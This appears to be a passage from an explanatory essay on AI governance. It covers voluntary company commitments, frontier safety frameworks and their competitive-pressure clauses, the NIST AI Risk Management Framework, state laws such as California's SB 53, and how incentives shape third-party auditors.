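In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed a year later. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft, and researching risks to society.

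*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses. A company got a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions, 30 for each of 16 companies, and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

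The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored 13%, but it had had much less time to meet its commitments.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

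All sixteen companies, however, had told the public what their models could do. They would presumably have done so without promising the White House, since they also use this information to sell the models.

These scores measure published evidence, and companies had promised to publish reports under only one of the eight commitments. A company might guard its model weights well but not disclose how, for fear of helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that some companies published useful information about their security.

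Some errors also favoured the companies. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but half of the companies made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The promise was only to protect children, so the researchers had little basis for deciding what would count as keeping it.

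Even a perfect score would have left important gaps. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compared the July commitments with NIST's framework and found too little on internal risk governance and on monitoring after release. It also found no proper link between risk assessment results and the decision to release a model, so a company could publish bad test results and release the model anyway.

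It is also unclear what the commitments changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better, not because it signed earlier. As with Responsible Care, the results may reflect which companies chose to join, but in this case nobody has data on what similar companies did without signing.

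### Seoul and the company safety frameworks

The companies' next promises were more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers agreed to define in advance the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how they would stay below it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed.

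Eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, the only three Chinese signatories. Publishing a document is about the easiest promise to keep and to check, so a 40% failure rate is a bad sign.

A typical company safety framework lists dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will use if a model acquires them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these documents against 65 criteria, partly taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low scores. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise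 that work.

Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept them. This vagueness matters more now that some governments have built such documents into law. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to disclose their practices and lets officials verify their claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

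A company may ignore a good framework or act carefully despite a poor one. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is one of the clearer cases of a framework affecting a release. The company could not rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards, as its framework required. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed its security standard, which no longer required it to guard against certain employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights.

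### If a rival goes ahead

Companies write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, make sure that the overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer.

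Anthropic had allowed itself a similar exception in 2024, and Google DeepMind had warned that its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up. It now distinguished between what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do. It replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports. METR, an independent evaluator, later criticised one of these reports for understating how fast AI was accelerating the company's research.

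The reasoning behind such changes has some merit. If careful companies stop and careless ones carry on, the careless ones will end up with the customers and the best models, and the world may be no safer. A conditional promise can also encourage cooperation, because rivals can see that their own restraint will make a difference.

But the same reasoning can lead every company to drop its safeguards. Suppose one of five developers releases a system without safeguards, creating a 1% yearly chance of a disaster. Criminals can now use that system, so each further unsafe system adds only 0.2 percentage points. Each of the other four companies can truthfully say that it adds little risk. Once all five have dropped their safeguards, the yearly chance is 1.8%, and every company except the first has followed its framework. OpenAI's conditions might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met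 them.

The companies have now stated in writing that they may drop their voluntary commitments under competitive pressure, much as an electricity company might drop its backup system when a cheaper rival appears. They deserve credit for saying so publicly, because anyone relying on these commitments can at least see how they might end.

The revisions also changed which harms the companies focus on. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left political manipulation mainly to its rules for users. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Each company decided on its own how to treat this risk to democracy.

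### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

However, in April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, the company set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

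Anthropic's decision to hold the model back is evidence that companies sometimes give up sales to protect outsiders. Most victims of a hacking wave would have had no connection to Anthropic. No law required the company to wait, and a rival could have overtaken it in the meantime.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The danger was therefore not just marketing, even if the announcement was also good advertising for the model.

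Anthropic also had its own reasons to be careful. People notice hacking quickly and can sometimes trace it, and Anthropic's customers include many companies that would have been among the victims. The restriction was also fairly short. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This is arguably how a responsible release should work, with defenders getting a head start and the public getting the model once the safeguards are ready.

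The episode is less clearly evidence that written commitments work. If Anthropic's leaders would have made the same decision without a framework, it is evidence of their own judgement, and leaders of other companies may have worse judgement or less money to spare. When one developer can cause a disaster alone, the risk depends more on the least careful developer than on the most careful one.

### Who uses the AI RMF?

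There is no reliable count of the organisations that use the AI RMF, because none of them has to register or report. Use is also hard to define, since a bank that tests every system for bias and a shop that has only listed NIST's four functions in a presentation can both call themselves users.

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turns the AI RMF into 60 statements about what an organisation does, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". An evaluator scores each statement and records the evidence, or scores only nine broader topics if there is no time for all 60. An investor could use the results to tell the bank from the shop, provided that somebody looked at the evidence.

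In early 2024, Dotan and colleagues judged that companies were far behind the practices NIST recommends, and called their efforts "sporadic and selective at best". In the 2022 figures they cited, 76% of large companies made public commitments on AI ethics, employed people to work on it or took part in public discussion of it, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% kept a log of incidents. These figures predate the AI RMF, which NIST released in January 2023, so they can't show whether the framework has improved companies' practices.

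Even good adoption figures would not show whether anyone was safer. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required members and non-members to report the same emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. To test the AI RMF the same way, a researcher would need to know which hospitals follow it, when each one started, and how many seriously ill patients triage tools missed, both at those hospitals and at hospitals that don't follow it. If only the hospitals that follow the AI RMF record their tools' mistakes, their tools will appear to make more mistakes.

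## Coordinated guidance and legal incentives to follow it

Coordinated guidance means advice, standards and thresholds that several organisations or regulators apply together. A small example would be hospitals all using the same method to count the patients their triage tools missed, which would at least let a researcher compare the hospitals. Coordinated guidance is the mildest of the Berkeley researchers' three suggestions, because nobody has to inspect a company or approve its product.

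### Ignorance, mismatched methods and the fear of going first

Shared guidance helps most when a company would act if it knew what to do. A small hospital doesn't have the resources to work out every way an AI system might fail, but it can read a list that others have written.

Guidance can also make test results comparable. Suppose two vendors each test a triage tool on 800 dangerously ill patients. One counts a miss whenever the tool fails to send a patient straight to a doctor, and finds 40 misses, or 5%. The other counts only the patients who died after such a mistake, finds eight, and advertises a miss rate of 1%. The second tool may be no better, and a hospital cannot tell until both vendors use the same definition of a miss.

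Some companies hold back from taking precautions because they are afraid to go first. Suppose five AI developers are each deciding whether to delay a release by a month for extra testing, which would save each an average of $8 million in lawsuits and repairs. If all five wait, the delay costs each $3 million, so each gains $5 million. If only one waits, it loses $15 million as customers go to its rivals, and ends up $7 million worse off. Every developer would like to wait if the others do, so a common standard that all five expect each other to follow may be enough to get them to wait.

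But suppose a developer could win $10 million worth of customers by releasing early while the other four wait, and would gain only $5 million by waiting. Better advice won't stop it from releasing early, because it already understands the danger and profits from ignoring it. Somebody has to make the early release less profitable, for example with a fine of more than $5 million.

In their letter, the UC Berkeley researchers (2021) call shared guidance "collective proprietary attention to known risks". The phrase is unclear, but their request for incident-reporting templates suggests that they wanted companies to pool what they know about dangers in the systems they own. It is less likely that "proprietary" is a slip for "proactive", which they use elsewhere in the letter. They also suggested adapting the procedures security experts use to disclose software flaws, which let a company warn others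 about a flaw without giving away its code.

### Looking for misuse and catastrophe

Three of the six Berkeley researchers then drafted some of the missing guidance with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, because they assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write detailed advice on catastrophic risks. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) contains text that NIST could adopt or that companies could use alongside the AI RMF.

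Their procedure for identifying misuse starts from the system's intended purpose. A team first lists other useful things people might do with the system, by brainstorming and by looking at what competitors' customers do. It then lists the ways people could misuse the system, by accident or on purpose. For each one, the team asks whether somebody could attack the system or use it to attack somebody else.

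For the grid company's software, the list might include a hacker who feeds it false readings of electricity demand, a customer who asks it which power lines would cause the largest blackout if they failed, and an engineer who runs it on a type of grid it wasn't designed for. The company would add these cases to its risk register and decide which uses to forbid. Barrett and colleagues want security, policy and ethics staff to take part alongside the product team. They also want the company to repeat the exercise at every major stage of the system's life and give outsiders a protected way to report misuse.

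The advice on catastrophes is mainly about not leaving things out. Teams should consider less likely scenarios as well as the most likely ones, and should not drop a scenario because nobody can yet measure its probability. They should also consider what might happen if the system runs for many years, and name events that would trigger a new assessment, such as AI abilities arriving sooner than expected.

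The team then rates each possible impact on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Barrett and colleagues took most of the scale from an older NIST guide to information security and added factors that could make an impact catastrophic for society. One is correlated failure, in which systems in several critical fields break down for the same reason. Another is correlated bias across large numbers of people, which could occur with a hiring tool that many employers share. A third is mis-specified goals, as when a company trains a system to maximise a convenient short-term measure that is a poor substitute for what people want.

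A severe effect on any one of the organisation, individuals, other organisations or society is enough for a "high" rating. This improves on the privacy worksheets, where the running app's sale of location data scored low because it would cost the company little. The sale would score high on this scale because somebody could use the data to find and kill a user.

But the company does not have to act on a high rating. Barrett and colleagues deliberately wrote guidance that would fit into enterprise risk management without imposing unreasonable costs, and they left the decision about each risk to the organisation. To explain why a company should care about society, they again pointed to its reputation, sales and legal liability. They asked reviewers and test users whether the guidance was clear and practical, which is a sensible test of a document but can't show whether the guidance prevents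 harm.

They also recommended a separate supplement for general-purpose AI. NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024, which covers twelve kinds of risk and suggests more than 200 actions (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*).

### Power stations, templates and a promise in Paris

A profile is a version of the AI RMF for a particular technology or sector. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note for NIST by Sheh and Stanley (2026), proposed one for critical infrastructure. It would cover AI in office computer systems and in the industrial systems that control physical equipment, where a mistake could open a valve or cut off a city's power. The sectors include energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

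The profile should be more useful to a grid operator than advice meant for every industry. An operator could copy the profile's recommendations into a purchase contract, and a software company could prepare one set of evidence for all its customers. But NIST describes the recommendations as practices for operators "to consider", so an operator could consider the backup control system, reject it, and still have followed the advice.

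NIST's draft on public documentation, released in July 2026, addresses the problem of mismatched methods by offering templates for describing AI models and their training data, so that buyers can compare products. NIST took comments until 16 September, as ANSI reports. The templates should especially help small organisations that have no documentation process of their own. A vendor with embarrassing test results can still leave them out, although buyers may notice the omission more easily if all the other vendors include theirs.

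Governments can also coordinate companies directly. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which could reveal a pattern that no company would see in its own records. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a company that signed and delays a release for safety still has to worry about losing ground to some of its largest rivals.

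### What competitors may tell one another

Companies sometimes say they can't cooperate on safety because competition law forbids it, which is partly true. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who share their prices or launch dates risk violating it.

Sharing technical warnings carries much less legal risk. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, because such information is usually technical and quite different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning could apply when AI companies tell one another about a method for bypassing safeguards, a failed test or an accident. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the most advanced AI developers, agreed in March 2025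 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities. They can reduce the legal risk further by sending reports to a neutral body that removes commercial details.

An agreement to act on the information is legally riskier than sharing it. The five developers in the example could probably share their test results, but a private agreement to delay their products by a month could look like a cartel, and a safety motive may not protect them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that this did not justify suppressing competition. A legislature can avoid this problem by ordering all five developers to wait.

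### When the government edits the framework

Public guidance changes with the government. A 2023 executive order promoted the AI RMF, and the next administration rescinded that order in January 2025, as Dhiman notes. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The government's reason was free speech. The plan argued that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, so federal policy should not push AI systems towards particular opinions. It called for the government to buy AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas". The concern about misinformation, at least, has some basis. In early 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that people had made the COVID-19 virus, then reversed the policy a few months later when more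 experts took a possible laboratory leak seriously. If a federal agency tells companies to reduce misinformation and other agencies make its advice a condition of their contracts, a company may remove lawful speech as a precaution.

Critics reply that the risks remain even if the words are deleted. A triage tool that fails patients who need an interpreter will fail them whether or not NIST mentions inclusion. The AI RMF also calls for varied teams for a practical reason. As UC Berkeley wrote in its letter, people from different backgrounds and departments notice different dangers. Critics can also argue that an instruction to drop certain subjects puts political pressure on a technical document.

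The critics have the better argument about risk management. NIST could have addressed the concern about speech by warning companies against suppressing lawful opinions, and still covered false information. The deletions also affect the harms that companies have the least reason to address alone. The Berkeley researchers listed disinformation, inequity and environmental damage among the risks to society.

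Private standards bodies are less affected by elections, but companies can influence them more easily. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring filled a meeting of the US National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its model electrical code. The Supreme Court later refused to shield one of the companies from an antitrust lawsuit over the vote. Any body that publishes coordinated guidance therefore needs rules about who may vote on it.

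### Contracts and courts

A customer can make voluntary guidance compulsory for its suppliers. Dhiman finds that US agencies increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline when they buy AI. A supplier's duty to follow it then comes from the contract. A supplier that breaches this duty may lose the work, and one that knowingly lies about complying may have to pay three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

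Cybersecurity provides a precedent in the Defense Department's requirement that contractors handling certain sensitive information follow a NIST security standard. The version in general use has 110 requirements. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in contracts with the department and NASA. The AI RMF would be harder to enforce this way because a supplier can follow it and still choose its own risk tolerance.

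A buyer can solve this by writing a limit into the contract. In the invented hospital trial, the nurses missed 6% of the dangerously ill patients who needed an interpreter and the tool missed 9%. A hospital could refuse to pay for any tool that missed more than 6% of the dangerously ill patients in any language group. But a contract protects outsiders only if the buyer cares about them, and a vendor that dislikes the limit can sell to another buyer.

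Courts can use guidance to decide whether a company took reasonable care. If it didn't, it is negligent and must pay for the harm it caused. Barrett and colleagues expect that courts and insurers may look for reasonable use of the AI RMF as part of due care in high-stakes settings. A company can still choose other precautions if it can persuade the court that they were reasonable.

An AI company could be held liable even if it was as careful as its competitors. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm after failing to receive radio weather warnings. The owners pointed out that few tugs carried reliable radios, but Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

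Negligence law can also discourage the testing that NIST recommends. If the hospital records that its tool misses more patients who need an interpreter and uses the tool anyway, a patient's lawyer could show the record to a jury. A hospital that never tested would have no such record, though its lawyers might still have to explain why it ignored well-known advice. If a court treated the AI RMF as the normal standard of care, there would be less legal advantage in not testing.

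### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour offers a more direct reward. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, discriminate unlawfully or violate constitutional rights. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The fine is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

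A company can escape liability if it discovers the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. It may choose the framework and set its own risk tolerance within it. This rewards companies for looking for their own violations. But few companies are likely to need the protection, because the state must already prove bad intent, and most of the harms that worried the Berkeley researchers come from carelessness or from many systems acting together.

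The Texas law also refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile. If a future administration weakens or strengthens that document, the condition for legal protection in Texas will change without a vote by the state legislature.

Colorado's 2024 law was broader than the Texas law, covering careless as well as deliberate discrimination. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. But Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, the year it was due to take effect, so there was little chance to test the defence.

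Whether a safe harbour makes people safer depends on what a company must do to earn it. The richer grid company would pay half the cost of a $10 billion blackout, so it buys the $20 million backup. Suppose a new law protects it from all lawsuits if it follows a framework that costs $1 million a year in paperwork and does not require a backup. The company will do the paperwork and drop the backup, which no longer saves it any money. If the framework does require the backup, the company has an even stronger reason to buy it, because spending $20 million avoids an average of $50 million a year in damages. Lawmakers should therefore be wary of offering full protection in return for using the AI RMF, because a company can follow it without adopting any particular safeguard.

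### Publish a framework and obey it

California requires the largest AI developers to write their own rules and then makes those rules binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. The main duties fall on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model, or begun to train one, with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must describe, among other things, how it:

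- decides which abilities would make a model dangerous
- reduces those dangers and takes them into account before a release
- uses outsiders to assess the risks
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- manages risks from models it uses only internally.

The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, send the state regular summaries about internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

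A company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about its compliance can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine.

The company still chooses its thresholds and safeguards, and whether to use outside assessors. It can remove trade secrets and security details from the published text. It can also weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The state does not have to approve the change, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

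The law gives developers a reason to promise less, just as the FTC's policy on broken privacy promises did. A developer that promises a $20 million safeguard in its framework risks a fine for leaving it out, but if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures", the attorney general will struggle to prove a violation. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would cost much less than the safeguard, although the bad publicity and any lawsuits would add to the cost.

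SB 53 also covers only a narrow set of harms. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Neither a hiring tool that rejects the same people everywhere nor a slow loss of trust in elections counts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the EU's code of practice for advanced models, by contrast, includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

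New York has amended its RAISE Act to closely resemble California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature's later amendments cut both maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports.

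Developers must comply with New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. As in California, they will choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but they may have less freedom because a new state office can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). For example, the office could require developers to state their limits precisely enough for an outsider to check.

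Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two, according to KPMG (2026). Like them, it requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it also makes an independent evaluation mandatory. KPMG suggests the three laws could become a national standard in practice, though the federal government may challenge them or Congress may override them.

Part of the case for these laws is that lawmakers may learn from them. Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that lawmakers may get the rules wrong if they act early, and may act only after a disaster if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while the state collects evidence for better laws. This is reasonable if officials read the evidence. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that regular summaries could become a formality, with developers filing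 them even when nothing has changed and officials unable to find the important ones.

Publication duties are still an advance on the Seoul commitments. Companies could ignore those commitments without a fine, but large developers covered by SB 53 can be fined for ignoring their duties. For a company that already published and followed a good framework, the main change is that it can no longer quietly stop doing so.

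### Flexibility, with penalties in reserve

Industry has some good arguments for leaving so much to companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) told NIST that one prescriptive framework would suit AI badly, because uses range from harmless office software to policing and medicine. It wanted companies to sort their systems into low and high risk and treat the two groups differently. It also warned that rules can conflict. For example, a law that forced a company to explain in detail how its model works might help criminals attack the model or extract private data. Experts had not yet agreed on how to measure qualities such as explainability, so a strict requirement might lock in a poor measure.

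The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was less convincing when it urged NIST not to list "avoiding risk" as a response, arguing that no technology can be free of risk. In risk management, avoiding a risk usually means giving up the activity that creates it. A city can avoid the risks of facial recognition at protests by not using it there. NIST kept avoidance as an option in version 1.0.

These are mostly arguments against detailed rules, and they don't show that companies should face no penalty for ignoring sensible ones. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed combining flexibility with force in a pyramid of enforcement. A regulator begins at the broad base with advice and persuasion. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally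 suspension or loss of the company's licence. If the company improves, the regulator moves back down.

Most companies should never come close to facing the harshest penalties, but they behave better under the milder measures because they know those penalties exist. The approach also avoids treating well-meaning companies as criminals, which would make them resentful. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations worked in much this way. Fellow engineers gave friendly advice, backed by a regulator that could close a power station.

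Ayres and Braithwaite also supported "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and the law punishes violations. Under SB 53, companies write their own rules and can be punished for violations, but no regulator approves the rules. Its enforcement pyramid is also very short, since the attorney general can sue for $1 million but cannot use SB 53 to keep a dangerous model off the market. New York's higher fine for repeat violations adds one small step. The federal government has used much stronger measures, including a June 2026 order that blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but without a published series of steps that would have let companies anticipate them.

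Graduated enforcement has a serious weakness when the possible harm is catastrophic. A regulator can begin with a friendly letter if a company's first mistake is a misleading privacy notice, but a letter would come too late if that mistake caused a pandemic. For such risks, the regulator would have to begin with some of its strongest sanctions, or respond to a broken promise before anyone gets hurt. It also has to find out that the company broke the promise, and in California it will depend largely on developers' publications, employees' reports and visible failures.

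## Structured audits by outsiders

A regulator can send somebody to look rather than wait for an employee's tip or a visible failure. A structured audit is an examination by an independent party against stated criteria, with defined access and a reported result.

People also use the word "audit" more loosely. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that a company can audit itself. Its own staff can see more of its data than an outsider can, but they have a conflict of interest. A company that tests its own product also usually chooses the test and decides whether anyone else sees the result.

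A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as break into a corporate network. An auditor may run one, but a high score doesn't show whether the developer has kept a promise to restrict the system. Unlike a certifier, an auditor can report problems without deciding whether anyone may use the system.

### From scope to correction

Suppose an outside auditor examines the hospital's triage tool a year after the hospital bought it. She and the hospital first agree on a scope, such as the version that ran in the emergency department last year. She can miss a lot if the scope is narrow. If the vendor has updated the tool since, her findings may not apply to the version that scores patients today. She also won't notice that nurses have stopped questioning the tool's scores if she looks only at the software.

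She also needs criteria. She might use the vendor's claim that the tool misses no more than 5% of dangerously ill patients, and the hospital's rule that a nurse must review every low score.

An audit is worth little unless the auditor has good access to data. For example, to count the cases that a hospital's AI tool missed, the auditor needs both the tool's scores and the patients' later diagnoses. The auditor should also choose the records, because the hospital could leave out embarrassing ones.

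She can then test the claims on a random sample. If a share r of the records is wrong and she checks n of them:

chance of finding at least one wrong record = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If 5% of the records are wrong, an auditor has a 64% chance of finding an error by checking 20 records and a 95% chance by checking 60. So she can detect widespread misreporting by checking a small sample. But if only one record in a thousand is wrong, checking 60 gives her a 6% chance.

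The auditor's report should explain what she found, how sure she is and what she could not examine. Suppose her results match those of the hospital's original trial, which found that the tool misses 5% of dangerously ill patients, as the vendor claimed, but 9% of those who need an interpreter. The hospital may point out factual mistakes in her draft, but it should not be able to change her conclusions.

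If only the hospital's board reads the report, other hospitals with the same tool will not learn about the 9%. Publishing the report also lets other experts check her work for mistakes.

Finally, the hospital should announce what it will change and by when, and somebody should check that it has made the changes. Otherwise, the auditor could report the same 9% every year. Kim and colleagues note that AI audits rarely lead to accountability in practice.

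### Auditing without a pass mark

The Berkeley researchers wanted audits to help monitor fields of use that people still understand poorly. They didn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that an auditor can start work before there is a requirement to check a system against. A certifier needs a requirement, and any requirement will be partly a guess if nobody knows how a new kind of tool fails. The auditor's findings may help a regulator set a sensible one later.

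When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the same US department as NIST, asked the public about AI accountability, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits could work before experts had agreed on criteria. NTIA concluded in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that audits should at least be able to check a company's claims about how well its system performs, what its limitations are and how the company controls it.

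Even this minimum is useful. An auditor could show that the triage vendor counted only deaths as misses, without deciding what miss rate is acceptable. She could also find that night-shift nurses never review low scores, even if hospital policy requires it.

In May 2026, for example, METR, the independent evaluator that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, assessed one from February. In that report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

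METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence since the model's release supported that conclusion, but it objected that Anthropic's report had not established this. Anthropic planned changes to the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one reflecting the planned changes, so readers could see what the company had got wrong the first time.

Without a pass mark, the hospital's auditor can establish that the tool misses 9% of dangerously ill patients who need an interpreter, but she can't tell the hospital that 9% is too many. If no law or contract sets a limit, the hospital may publish her report and keep using the tool.

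### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a competent auditor may have reasons not to report what she finds. Suppose she expects to earn $100,000 in future profit from a client who will leave if she writes an unfavourable report. If she lies, there is a 1% chance that a regulator will find out and take away her licence, which is worth $2 million to her. Lying therefore costs her $20,000 on average and saves her $100,000.

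If the regulator rechecked enough of an auditor's work to have a 20% chance of catching a lie, lying would cost her $400,000 on average. Alternatively, the regulator could choose her clients, so they could not threaten to leave.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, argues that an auditor with many clients also has a reputation to protect. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. The example is at least as strong as evidence that reputation doesn't keep auditors honest, because Andersen approved the books despite having one of the best reputations in accounting. In 2000, Enron had paid it about $52 million, roughly half of it for work other than auditing.

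Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US stock market regulator had argued for this. Companies still choose and pay the firms that check their accounts.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year and measures pollution in the plant's air and waste water.

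Audit team members needed relevant degrees, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the experiment, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The state regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

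For the experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The other plants kept the old system. Under the new one:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
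- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system to check the auditors' honesty. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just below it. For particulates, which are harmful to breathe, they reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues.

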